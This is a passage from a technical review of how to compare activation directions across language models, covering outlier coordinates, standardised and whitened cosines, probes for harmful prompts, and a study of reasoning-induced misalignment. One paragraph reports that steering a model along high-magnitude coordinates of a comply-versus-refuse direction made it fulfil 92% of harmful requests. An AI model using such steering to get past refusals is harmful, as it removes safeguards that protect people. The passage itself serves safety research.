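which is 0.5 for an average coordinate and 1 for a coordinate that the matrix ignores. For matrices that write to the residual stream, the score uses rows instead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took each coordinate's highest score over all layers and compared the massive coordinates with the rest. The table gives the range over the four models. Separation is 1 if every massive coordinate scores higher than every other coordinate, 0 if there is no tendency, and negative if the massive ones tend to score lower.

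| Matrix | Median score of massive coordinates | Implied squared weight, relative to average | Separation from other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 0.70 to 0.78 | 28% to 43% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Attention queries | 0.63 to 0.66 | 52% to 59% | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Attention keys | 0.53 to 0.59 | 69% to 89% | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Feed-forward input | 0.59 to 0.66 | 52% to 69% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
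| Attention output | 0.49 to 0.51 | 96% to 104% | −0.82 to −0.15 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.49 | 104% | −0.88 to −0.46 |

The key matrices are the main exception, since they weight massive coordinates only a little less than others. A second measure, based on the input directions to which a matrix responds least, does show a strong effect for keys. The weaker result on the first measure still fits the role of massive activations in attention sinks. Sinks work because the first token has a distinctive key, which the key matrix could not produce from coordinates to which it gave no weight. The last two rows show that layers can still write to massive coordinates as easily as to others.

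The word "blindness" exaggerates the effect. The separation is nearly perfect for most input matrices, but it only reflects how the weights rank. The weights themselves are moderately lower, and the table uses each coordinate's most extreme layer, so a typical layer probably gives these coordinates more weight. The study also defined massive coordinates loosely, as any that exceeded five times the median at some token, although only five to ten per model qualified.

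No single matrix is responsible for the massive activations. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model with value matrices constrained to weight all coordinates equally, the largest activation fell only from about 2,270 to 2,100, and the other input matrices remained insensitive to the massive coordinates.

When a layer has low input weights for a dominant dimension, the cosine between two directions can overstate how similar their effects on that layer are. In the earlier example, two directions had a cosine of 0.71 because they shared one entry of 100. Suppose both pass through a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and equally long, except that the column for the large entry has a third of the usual squared length. A third is the median for the value matrices of the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama. Ignoring normalisation, the large entry now contributes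 3,333 to each output's squared length instead of 10,000, while the other entries still contribute 4,095. The cosine between the outputs is 0.45. If the column for the large entry were zero, the cosine would be about 0.

Accounting for the measured insensitivity removes some of the apparent similarity in this example, but more than half remains. The table covers only matrices inside the layers. The output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into next-token predictions, can have a quite different sensitivity to dominant coordinates.

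### Coordinates that favour common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked all activation values by magnitude over 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for coordinates whose median value was in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand. Unlike massive activations, these coordinates are large for most inputs.

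Setting the outlier coordinates to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most models, the outlier coordinates bias predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B and zeroed everything else, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" made up almost a third of its predictions. Zeroing only the outliers increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

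OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are exceptions. Zeroing the outliers lowered their accuracy by less than half a point, and in OPT-13B the outliers' contributions to the output nearly cancelled. Zeroing a coordinate removes its constant level as well as its variation, so the accuracy losses may exaggerate how much the variation matters. Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so the result is weaker evidence about directions from the middle of a model.

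Still, a direction from the last layer could easily have large values in these coordinates. If fine-tuning on any kind of short, plain answer makes a model favour common words, several fine-tunes could shift these coordinates the same way. The resulting similarity would be real and would affect the output, but would have little to do with the behaviour under study.

### Coordinates that carry a task or a subject

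Fine-tuning can also put task information into dominant coordinates. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* examined eight small models before and after fine-tuning on five yes-or-no language tasks, with four random seeds per task. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. It then tried to predict the answers in each task from the highest-variance coordinate alone, based on whether its value was above or below a threshold.

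| Model | Outliers before fine-tuning | Outliers after fine-tuning | Mean accuracy, whole model | Mean accuracy, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 80.5% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 80.1% | 74.7% |
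| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 84.7% | 75.0% |

The counts overstate the growth in any one model, because the "after" column includes every coordinate that was an outlier in any of the 20 fine-tuned versions, while the "before" column describes a single base model. Still, one coordinate in GPT-2 was nearly as accurate as the whole model at judging whether a sentence answers a question (85.9% versus 87.8%). In BERT, the highest-variance coordinate did much worse on that task, but the fifth-highest came within 1% of the whole model.

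An accurate threshold on a coordinate shows that the coordinate contains the answer, but not that the model uses it. The task may also cause the high variance, because training a model to separate two classes pushes their activations apart and raises the variance of any coordinate that separates them. If a researcher computes standardised cosines using standard deviations from the same texts that define the behaviour, the coordinates that best express the behaviour may therefore be divided by the largest standard deviations, which shrinks the signal. Estimating the standard deviations from ordinary text in the base model avoids this.

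Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, looked for coordinates that matter for particular subjects. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B. Zeroing the tenth most damaging coordinate lowered it by only about four points in either model.

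These figures are partly the result of selection, because Roh and colleagues chose the worst coordinate using the same questions on which they measured the loss. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question is worth two percentage points. A fairer method is to choose the coordinate with the largest average magnitude on 50 separate questions, and removing that coordinate still lowered accuracy by 11.4% on average. In Qwen, the worst-case accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model had stopped answering properly rather than lost its knowledge of one subject.

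Their main example, coordinate 334 in Gemma, ranks first for both biology and mathematics and responds strongly to topic words. On a question about cellular respiration, it reached 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs". But it also reached 2,048 at the marker that begins every text, so zeroing it deletes a massive activation as well, which probably causes part of the damage. Other coordinates give cleaner evidence of specialisation. For example, coordinate 2106 responds to terms such as "ATP" in biology questions but has no such focus in mathematics.

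Roh and colleagues also tested large coordinates by adding to them. They computed a difference of means between complying with requests and refusing them, then added only its entries in high-magnitude coordinates, about 13% of the total. At the best setting, the model complied with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for the full direction and under 60% for the same number of random coordinates. High-magnitude coordinates evidently contain much of the behavioural signal for refusal. But 13% is hundreds of coordinates, so this is little evidence about the effect of deleting only the top one or ten.

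### Separating the two kinds of dominant coordinate

Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish massive values at a few tokens from coordinates that are large or variable across many tokens. The massive values act as constants, and removing their variation does little harm to the model. The other coordinates can carry information about the next word, the task or the subject. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* compared the two, using an earlier definition of outlier features that requires large values at 6% or more of tokens. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them contained massive activations.

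In Gemma, coordinate 334 has a massive activation of 2,048 at the opening marker, but it also responds to "biology". Deleting the coordinate would remove both, while excluding the opening marker would remove only the massive activation. It is therefore safer to deal with massive activations by leaving out the tokens where they occur. When a direction comes from the last token of a prompt, researchers should check whether that token has a massive activation, especially if it is a newline or other delimiter.

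### What a fall in cosine shows

Deleting dominant coordinates may delete the signal when those coordinates vary across many tokens. Suppose that a behaviour depends on one large coordinate in two fine-tunes. The cosine between their directions might drop from 0.71 to 0 when that coordinate is deleted, but it would drop by the same amount if the coordinate were irrelevant to the behaviour. The calculation cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the vectors, without running the model.

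For the same reason, deletion is a legitimate test of where the similarity lies. If deleting one coordinate drops the cosine from 0.71 to 0, the two directions agree in that coordinate and are otherwise unrelated. This rules out broad agreement across thousands of coordinates, which readers might assume from a cosine of 0.71. The agreement may still be meaningful, but the researcher now has a much narrower claim to test, which is that this coordinate carries the behaviour in both models.

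If the agreement comes from massive activations, it should disappear when the researcher extracts the directions again without the affected tokens. If it comes from a general preference for common words, directions for unrelated behaviours in the same models should have similar entries in the dominant coordinate. If neither explanation holds, the coordinate may well contribute to the behaviour. Researchers can test this by ablating or steering with the deleted part of the direction and the remainder separately, to see which affects the behaviour.

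If the cosine stays high after deletion, this shows only that the deleted coordinates were not the sole source of the similarity. The remaining similarity could still come from fine-tuning drift, which would survive the deletion almost intact if it were spread over thousands of coordinates.

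## A base model and its distilled successors: raw and standardised cosines

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is less drastic than deleting the largest ones, because it keeps every coordinate in the comparison. Tsatsos compared directions for harmful requests in base models and in models fine-tuned from them, with and without this standardisation. In one family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out, while the standardised cosine stayed near 0.82.

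### The models and the safety direction

Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on its successors, using four base models and two successors of each. One successor is the developer's own chat model, and the other is a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

The prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes use the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided them into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that resemble it. In each of eight folds, he held out one group for testing and used the other seven to train the probe and compute the safety direction (mean unsafe activation minus mean safe activation). For each fold, he chose the layer where a difference of means best separated the training prompts.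 In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven folds used layers 17 to 19 and one used layer 27, the last. In Qwen2.5-14B, the chosen layers ranged from 27 to 45.

He then applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the successors. The table gives the AUC (the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one) and the angle between the standardised safety directions of base and successor. OR-Bench is a separate test set, on which the probe must separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful.

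| Base model | AUC on base (XSTest) | Angle, distilled | AUC change, distilled (XSTest / OR-Bench) | Angle, chat | AUC change, chat (XSTest / OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 / −0.010 | 33.6° | −0.006 / +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 / +0.042 | 24.2° | +0.017 / +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 / +0.011 | 17.4° | +0.027 / +0.053 |
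| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 / −0.015 | 17.1° | +0.006 / +0.011 |

The probes lost almost nothing, although small losses are still possible. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval on XSTest extends down to −0.045, and it is too narrow because the folds share most of their prompts.

### What the cosines imply about rotation

For the distilled models, Tsatsos computed the cosine between safety directions in three ways: with both models divided by the base model's standard deviations, with each divided by its own, and without scaling.

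| Base model | Base model's scale | Each model's own scale | Raw, mean | Raw, range over folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

He set the raw cosines aside because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them. Squaring the standardised cosines gives the share of the successor's direction that lies along the base model's, which is between 67% and 74%. Both models saw the same prompts, so shared sampling error could have inflated the cosines, but a correction using random halves of the data changed them by no more than 0.03.

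The distilled successors kept most of the base model's geometry, so a cosine of 0.82 is not good evidence that distillation preserved the representation of safety in particular. Tsatsos built 38 more directions from labels unrelated to safety, 35 of them by splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The safety direction had rotated slightly more than all 35 of those in three families and slightly less in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. In a preliminary run with models trained only by reinforcement learning, the safety directions had cosines of at least 0.999 with the base model's because the training had hardly changed the activations.

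Two fine-tuned models' directions can also both be close to the base model's but far from each other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distilled model's direction is 35° from the base model's, and the chat model's is 24° from it. The angle between the distilled and chat models' directions could therefore be anything from about 11° to 59°, which corresponds to cosines from 0.98 to 0.51.

### Standardising two directions

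The calculation starts with a set of reference texts. The researcher runs the base model on them and records activations at the same layer, averaged over the same tokens, as for the directions. The averaging has to match because a mean over eight tokens varies less than a single token does, and by a different factor in each coordinate. The researcher then computes the standard deviation σᵢ of each coordinate and divides entry *i* of both directions by it. The cosine becomes

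$$\cos_\sigma(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2/\sigma_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Tsatsos standardises his probes with the XSTest training prompts and apparently uses the same values for the directions. *All Bark and No Bite* took its standard deviations from a general corpus, which avoids shrinking the coordinates that best separate the two classes. The shrinkage is often mild. With equal-sized classes whose means are one within-class standard deviation apart, the overall standard deviation is 12% larger than the within-class one. When the means are four standard deviations apart, it is more than twice as large.

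Both models should share one set of standard deviations, because otherwise the cosine mixes changes in the direction with changes in the units. Suppose a base model and its fine-tune have the same difference of means, (1, 1), but the second coordinate has become more variable in the fine-tune for some unrelated reason, so the standard deviations are (1, 1) in the base model and (1, 3) in the fine-tune. Dividing each difference by its own model's standard deviations gives (1, 1) and (1, 0.33). The cosine between these is 0.89, an angle of 27°, even though the original directions are identical.

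Scaling each model's difference of means by that model's own standard deviations can cause the opposite error and hide a change made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning triples every value in the second coordinate, the difference of means and the standard deviations both change from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The scaled difference is (1, 1) for both models, so the cosine is 1. Dividing both differences by the base model's standard deviations gives a cosine of 0.89.

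The choice of reference made little difference in Tsatsos's data. The two versions differ by at most 0.013 at the layers he used and 0.025 at any layer, which suggests that distillation mostly preserved the relative spread of the coordinates. The base model is still the natural reference for comparing several fine-tunes, because using it favours none of them. But it can fail when a coordinate hardly varies before fine-tuning. If σ is 0.01 in the base model and fine-tuning shifts the coordinate by 0.5, the standardised entry is 50, so the correction creates a new dominant coordinate. Setting a minimum σ prevents this.

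### Probe weights scale the other way

The weights of a linear probe need to be multiplied by the standard deviations rather than divided by them. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 100 and 1, and the class means differ by (50, 1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives a standardised difference of (0.5, 1). If a probe has weights (0.02, 1) on the raw activations, the gap between its scores for the two class means is 0.02 × 50 + 1 × 1 = 2, and each coordinate contributes half.

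Multiplying the probe's raw weights by the standard deviations gives (2, 1), and these weights produce the same scores on standardised activations. The gap is then 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, as before. Dividing the weights instead would give (0.0002, 1) and a gap of 1.0001, so the first coordinate would seem to contribute almost nothing.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a general version for the last layer. If two models give identical output scores, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map relates their activations, and the inverse transpose of that map relates the vectors applied to those activations. Standardising is the special case where the map only rescales coordinates, which is why Tsatsos divides his probes' weights by the standard deviations before comparing them.

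The raw weights of the base model's probe and the distilled model's own probe had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77. In three of the four families, these cosines were more stable across folds than those of the raw safety directions, as expected, because a coordinate with large values needs only a small raw weight. The exception was Qwen2.5-32B, where the raw safety directions were already fairly stable. Each probe had at most 400 training prompts and at least 3,584 coordinates, so many different weight vectors would separate the classes. Two probes can therefore differ even if the underlying directions agree, so the lower cosines do not show a larger rotation, and Tsatsos treats them as lower bounds. Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem with linear classifiers, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) offers guidelines on which methods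 support which interpretations.

### Why the spread across folds is a warning

Any two folds share six of their seven training groups, so a cosine that describes the models should barely change from fold to fold. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the published interval implies that the standardised cosine had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across folds, while the raw cosine had a range of 0.36.

The formula for dominant coordinates shows how this could happen. If the cosine on the ordinary coordinates is about 0.82, a raw cosine of 0.99 requires matching dominant entries that hold 94% of each direction's squared length. A raw cosine of 0.63 would result if the dominant entries held 41% of the squared length in one model and none in the other. When one or two entries hold so much of the squared length, the cosine depends on a few noisy numbers, even if the vectors have thousands of coordinates.

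Those entries may have come from Tsatsos's averaging window. It covers the last eight tokens, and some XSTest prompts are short enough for it to include the first token, where massive activations mostly occur. "How can I kill a Python process?", for example, is about eight tokens. Suppose a coordinate reaches 4,000 at the first token and is near zero elsewhere. Its average over an eight-token prompt is then about 500. If 10% of the unsafe prompts and 8% of the safe ones are that short, the safety direction gets an entry of about 10. If leaving out a different group makes both shares 9%, the entry vanishes. Part of the spread could also come from the fold that used layer 27, since activations there have gone through the model's final normalisation.

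Instability across folds is a reason to distrust a raw cosine, but a stable one can also be misleading. For Qwen2.5-32B, the raw cosine never fell below 0.92, and its mean of 0.976 corresponds to a rotation of 13°, compared with 30.5° after standardisation. A raw cosine will be both stable and misleading if a dominant coordinate differs between the classes by the same amount in every fold.

### Why a probe survives the rotation

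A probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along its weight vector. If fine-tuning moves the safety direction partly into directions perpendicular to that vector, the probe doesn't detect the movement. Lee and Kondor call such directions probe-invisible.

Tsatsos compared the results with a simple model in which the two classes are round clouds of equal size. In this model, if the successor's direction has turned by an angle θ from the probe's, the probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the clouds, which is 82% to 86% for these angles. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models. This is consistent with some of the rotation not affecting how well the probes separated the classes, but the evidence is weak because the uncertainty within each family is larger than most of the differences and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

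AUC also makes the loss look smaller. In the same simple model, a separation of *d′* standard deviations gives

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930. Keeping only 82% of its separation would lower that to about 0.89, so even the full loss predicted by a 35° rotation costs only 0.04. The successors were also slightly easier to separate than their base models, which offset some of the loss.

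Successful transfer therefore shows that the base model's probe can still detect the distinction in the successor. It does not show that the directions are the same, or that the direction affects whether the successor refuses, since Tsatsos measured no behaviour. The distinction is also partly superficial, because the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

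### Models with different bases

Models built from different base models have unrelated coordinates and often different widths, so no choice of standard deviations makes their directions comparable. Researchers must first fit a map from one space to the other. The usual method is Procrustes analysis, which runs both models on the same texts and finds the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, this requires equal dimensions, matched examples and a linear relation between the spaces. A rotation also preserves all distances, but by Lee and Kondor's result, two models with identical outputs can differ by stretching as well.

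In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) compared directions both with and without such a map. They gave four open models 60 scenarios for each of two value axes, each scenario with two defensible options. For each model and axis, they computed a direction as the difference of means between the model's two kinds of answer. The directions from Qwen3-8B, a-vibe and T-lite all have 4,096 coordinates, so they compared these without a map. Five of the six cosines were between −0.021 and 0.025. The sixth, between a-vibe and T-lite on the axis from sacred to secular values, was 0.296.

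Didenko and colleagues put the cosine of 0.296 at 18.9 standard deviations from zero, using 1/√*d* as the standard deviation. This overstates the evidence, because chance cosines between real activations spread more widely. The directions were also not standardised, so a few large coordinates could account for the 0.296. The low cosines are hard to interpret too. The best layer for a probe of obedient versus emancipative values was layer 3 in Qwen3 and layer 22 in T-lite, and directions from such different depths could be perpendicular even in closely related models. Inserting T-lite's directions into Qwen3 flipped seven of eight choices on one axis and nine of nine on the other, although the cosines were below 0.01. Those samples are tiny, however, and a strong enough push along any of many directions might flip a choice between two options.

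The fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, has 3,584 coordinates. To compare it with the others, Didenko and colleagues reduced every model to 59 principal components and applied a Procrustes rotation. The cosines ranged from −0.426 to 0.782, with the highest between Gemma and T-lite. These pairs are different from the ones with cosines near zero, so the increase does not show that alignment uncovered a similarity between the same models. Didenko and colleagues also warn that the procedure can create artefacts when there are few examples.

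Here there were very few. Sixty centred points span only 59 dimensions, and a rotation in 59 dimensions has 1,711 adjustable parameters. If the rotation was fitted to the same 60 scenarios that defined the directions, it could match a good deal of pure noise. Let *X* and *Y* be the two centred sets of activations, and suppose that they are unrelated and spread evenly over the 59 dimensions. After the best rotation, two differences of means computed with the same labels have an expected cosine of roughly

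$$\frac{\text{sum of the singular values of } X^\top Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}\approx\frac{3}{4},$$

where the 3/4 is the limit for large random matrices. Two models with nothing in common would have a cosine of about 0.75.

This case is idealised because real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, which leaves the rotation less freedom. If they were spread over only ten dimensions, the same calculation would give about a third. Disagreement between the models' answers would lower the figure further. So 0.782 may well reflect some real similarity, but the cosine alone is not enough to tell how much.

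### Repeating the fit in the null

To estimate the chance level, a researcher has to put unrelated data through the whole procedure, including the fit. One way is to shuffle the second model's activations among the texts while keeping the labels fixed, then recompute its direction, refit the rotation and recompute the cosine. Repeating this many times shows the cosines that fitting produces when the two models' activations no longer correspond.

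Shuffling the labels independently in each model is not enough when a rotation has been fitted to the same texts. The rotation also fits noise, which can raise the real cosine because the labels match across the two models. Independent shuffles break that match, so they would give cosines around zero and would not show how much the noise contributes. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) uses independent shuffles for directions in word embeddings from two languages, recomputing both directions after each shuffle, and its null distribution centres on zero. The method works there because the embeddings stay fixed.

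In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) uses a different similarity measure to show how much of a similarity score can come from fitting. Rahbar trained small language models to make their activations resemble brain scans of people reading the same sentences. In the smallest model, training raised the similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34. When the scans were shuffled among the sentences, training still raised the score to 0.31.

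Another solution is to fit the rotation on one set of texts and compute the directions on another, so that the rotation cannot match noise in the directions. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) fits its rotations on half of the sentences and reports similarity relative to untrained models. With a rotation fitted on separate texts, cosines between unrelated directions in 59 dimensions would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at least 0.13, eight times the 0.016 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

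Untrained models are a useful second baseline because their similarity can be surprisingly high. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Procrustes similarity of 0.95 between randomly initialised copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but only 0.11 to 0.12 between the trained models.

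## Reasoning and safety directions: what whitening changes

Whitening uses the full covariance matrix, so it also corrects for dominant directions that standardisation misses because they are spread over many coordinates. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to compare a direction for correct reasoning with a direction for refusing harmful requests. The whitened cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the later ones, which they took as a sign that training a model to reason can make it less safe. They compared two behaviours in one model, but the same calculation can compare one behaviour across several fine-tunes.

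### Two directions in one model

Zhu and colleagues define reasoning-induced misalignment as a loss of safety, while reasoning holds up, after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked answers to mathematics, coding and general problems. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model (3B) and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model (7B), while reasoning scores stayed about the same. None of the other settings they tried met this definition: a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, and the 3B model with a different mathematics dataset.

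They extracted both directions before this fine-tuning. For the safety direction, they paired each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant reply. The direction is the mean activation at the end of the refusals minus the mean at the end of the compliant conversations. Every refusal used the same wording, so the direction may partly represent that text.

The reasoning direction is the mean for correct solutions minus the mean for incorrect ones, averaged over four sets of mathematics and science problems. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts, so the direction also separates reference text from model-written text.

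| Whitened cosine | 3B (36 layers) | 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | +0.471 | +0.264 |
| Negative from | layer 10 | layer 4 |
| Mean over the layers first chosen for treatment | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Most negative | −0.231 (layer 30) | −0.747 (layer 26) |
| Last layer | −0.034 | −0.708 |

Zhu and colleagues call the coupling modest, with an average size of about 0.13. That figure is accurate for the 3B model, but the average over all layers of the 7B model is 0.22. They don't report the raw cosines, so readers can't tell how much whitening changed these values.

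### Deriving the whitened cosine

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a set of reference activations, with the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal. Whitening multiplies every activation by a matrix *W*, chosen so that the results have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations:

$$W\Sigma W^\top = I.$$

Rearranging gives $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$. A direction *u* becomes *Wu*, so the dot product of two whitened directions is

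$$(Wu)^\top (Wv)=u^\top W^\top W v=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Dividing by the two whitened lengths gives the whitened cosine:

$$\cos_w(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v)}}.$$

Many matrices *W* meet the condition, but they all give the same cosine because the cosine depends on *W* only through $W^\top W$. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ², and the formula becomes the standardised cosine.

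Two coordinates that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98 can illustrate the effect of the correlations. The directions *u* = (1.1, 0.9) and *v* = (0.9, 1.1) have a raw cosine of 0.98. Standardising leaves this unchanged because both standard deviations are already 1.

The activations have a standard deviation of 1.41 along the direction where the two coordinates rise and fall together, and 0.14 along the direction where one rises as the other falls. Measured in these standard deviations, *u* is about (1.005, 1) and *v* is about (1.005, −1). The products of their first and second components nearly cancel, so the whitened cosine is 0.005.

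### What a negative whitened cosine implies

In linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, $\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the weight vector that separates two classes whose means differ by *v* and whose members have covariance Σ. The product $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ is therefore the change in the classifier's score when an activation moves by *u*. Roughly, a negative whitened cosine between the reasoning and safety directions means that moving along the reasoning direction makes such a classifier less likely to predict refusal.

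Zhu and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that improving reasoning pushes activations away from the safety direction. They measure that movement with an ordinary dot product, which can have the opposite sign from the whitened cosine. If two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) have a raw cosine of +0.45 and a whitened cosine of −0.68. With the first as the reasoning direction and the second as the safety direction, moving along the first would bring an activation closer to refusal as measured by the dot product, so this step of their argument depends on the raw cosine.

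The two models' training results don't follow the whitened cosine closely either. In the layers where fine-tuning most affected harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, the whitened cosine averaged −0.13 in both models. Fine-tuning moved the 7B model's activations away from refusal in all of these layers, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged −0.013.

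They also found that this movement correlated with the change in harmfulness from prompt to prompt, at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Negative values mean movement away from refusal, so a positive correlation supports their account only if they calculated the change as the original model's harmfulness score minus the fine-tuned model's, and they do not say whether they did.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on squared movement along the safety direction. In the 7B model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 cut the harmful share from 25.3% to 11.3%. Extending it to layers 20 to 23, where the whitened cosine is much more negative (−0.31 to −0.42), raised the share to 19.3%. In the 3B model, a wider penalty worked better. The harmful share was 18.7% with the penalty on layers 20 to 26 and 10.0% with it on layers 19 to 32. The size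 of the cosine was therefore a poor guide to where the penalty would work.

The evidence for the intervention also has gaps. In the 3B model, the harmful share was 7.7% at a penalty strength of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary between training runs by nearly as much as the size of the effect. The experiments varied the penalty's layers and strength but not its direction, so a penalty along an unrelated direction might also have helped, simply by limiting how much training changed the model.

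### Six hundred activations in thousands of dimensions

The whitened cosine requires the inverse of Σ, which exists only if the reference activations vary in every direction. Zhu and colleagues estimated Σ from 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Once their mean is subtracted, the 600 activations span at most 599 dimensions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 1,449 of the 3B model's 2,048 dimensions and at least 2,985 of the 7B model's 3,584.

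To make the matrix invertible, they added a ridge, a constant of 0.001, to the variance in every direction. A direction with estimated variance λ then has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+0.001}.$$

The weight for a direction is about 1 if its variance is 1, but 1,000 if the sample has no variance in that direction. The 1,000 comes entirely from the choice of ridge.

The reported condition number, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest after adding the ridge, stays below 400,000, so a computer can invert the matrix accurately. The weights may still be wrong, because an unsampled direction could count up to 400,000 times as much as the most dominant one.

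Suppose that two directions each have 99% of their squared length in the sampled dimensions, where every variance is 1 and their cosine is 0.5. The other 1% lies in unsampled dimensions, where their cosine is −0.25. Their raw cosine is 0.49. The whitened cosine depends on the ridge:

| Ridge | Share of whitened squared length from unsampled dimensions | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | −0.18 |
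| 0.01 | 51% | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | 10% | +0.43 |
| 1 | 2% | +0.49 |

The real share of the directions' squared length outside the sampled dimensions could be far more than 1%, because Zhu and colleagues took the covariance from the ends of prompts and the directions from the ends of full conversations, which may vary in quite different ways. A random direction in the 7B model would have 83% of its squared length outside those dimensions.

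The same weights magnify sampling error. If the true variance in an unsampled dimension is 0.1, its weight should be about 10, so a weight of 1,000 makes any squared error there 100 times too large. With the correct covariance, whitening would spread the sampling error evenly over all dimensions.

A fixed ridge also has different effects at different depths. Activations tend to grow through the network, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the very large movements in the 3B model's final layers to this growth. Where most variances are far below 0.001, the ridge is much larger than they are, so the result is close to the raw cosine. Where variances are large, the ridge barely affects the sampled dimensions, and the unsampled ones dominate the result. Part of the fall from +0.47 to −0.23 in the 3B model could therefore come from a change in the correction, even if the relation between the two directions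 stayed the same.

Other studies have used far more data per dimension. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduced each model to 500 principal components and estimated the covariance from 10,000 items. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) used up to 100,000 samples for models with at most 768 coordinates.

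A standard result about random matrices shows how much this matters. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates would fall approximately in these ranges:

| Study | Dimensions | Samples | Estimated variances (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
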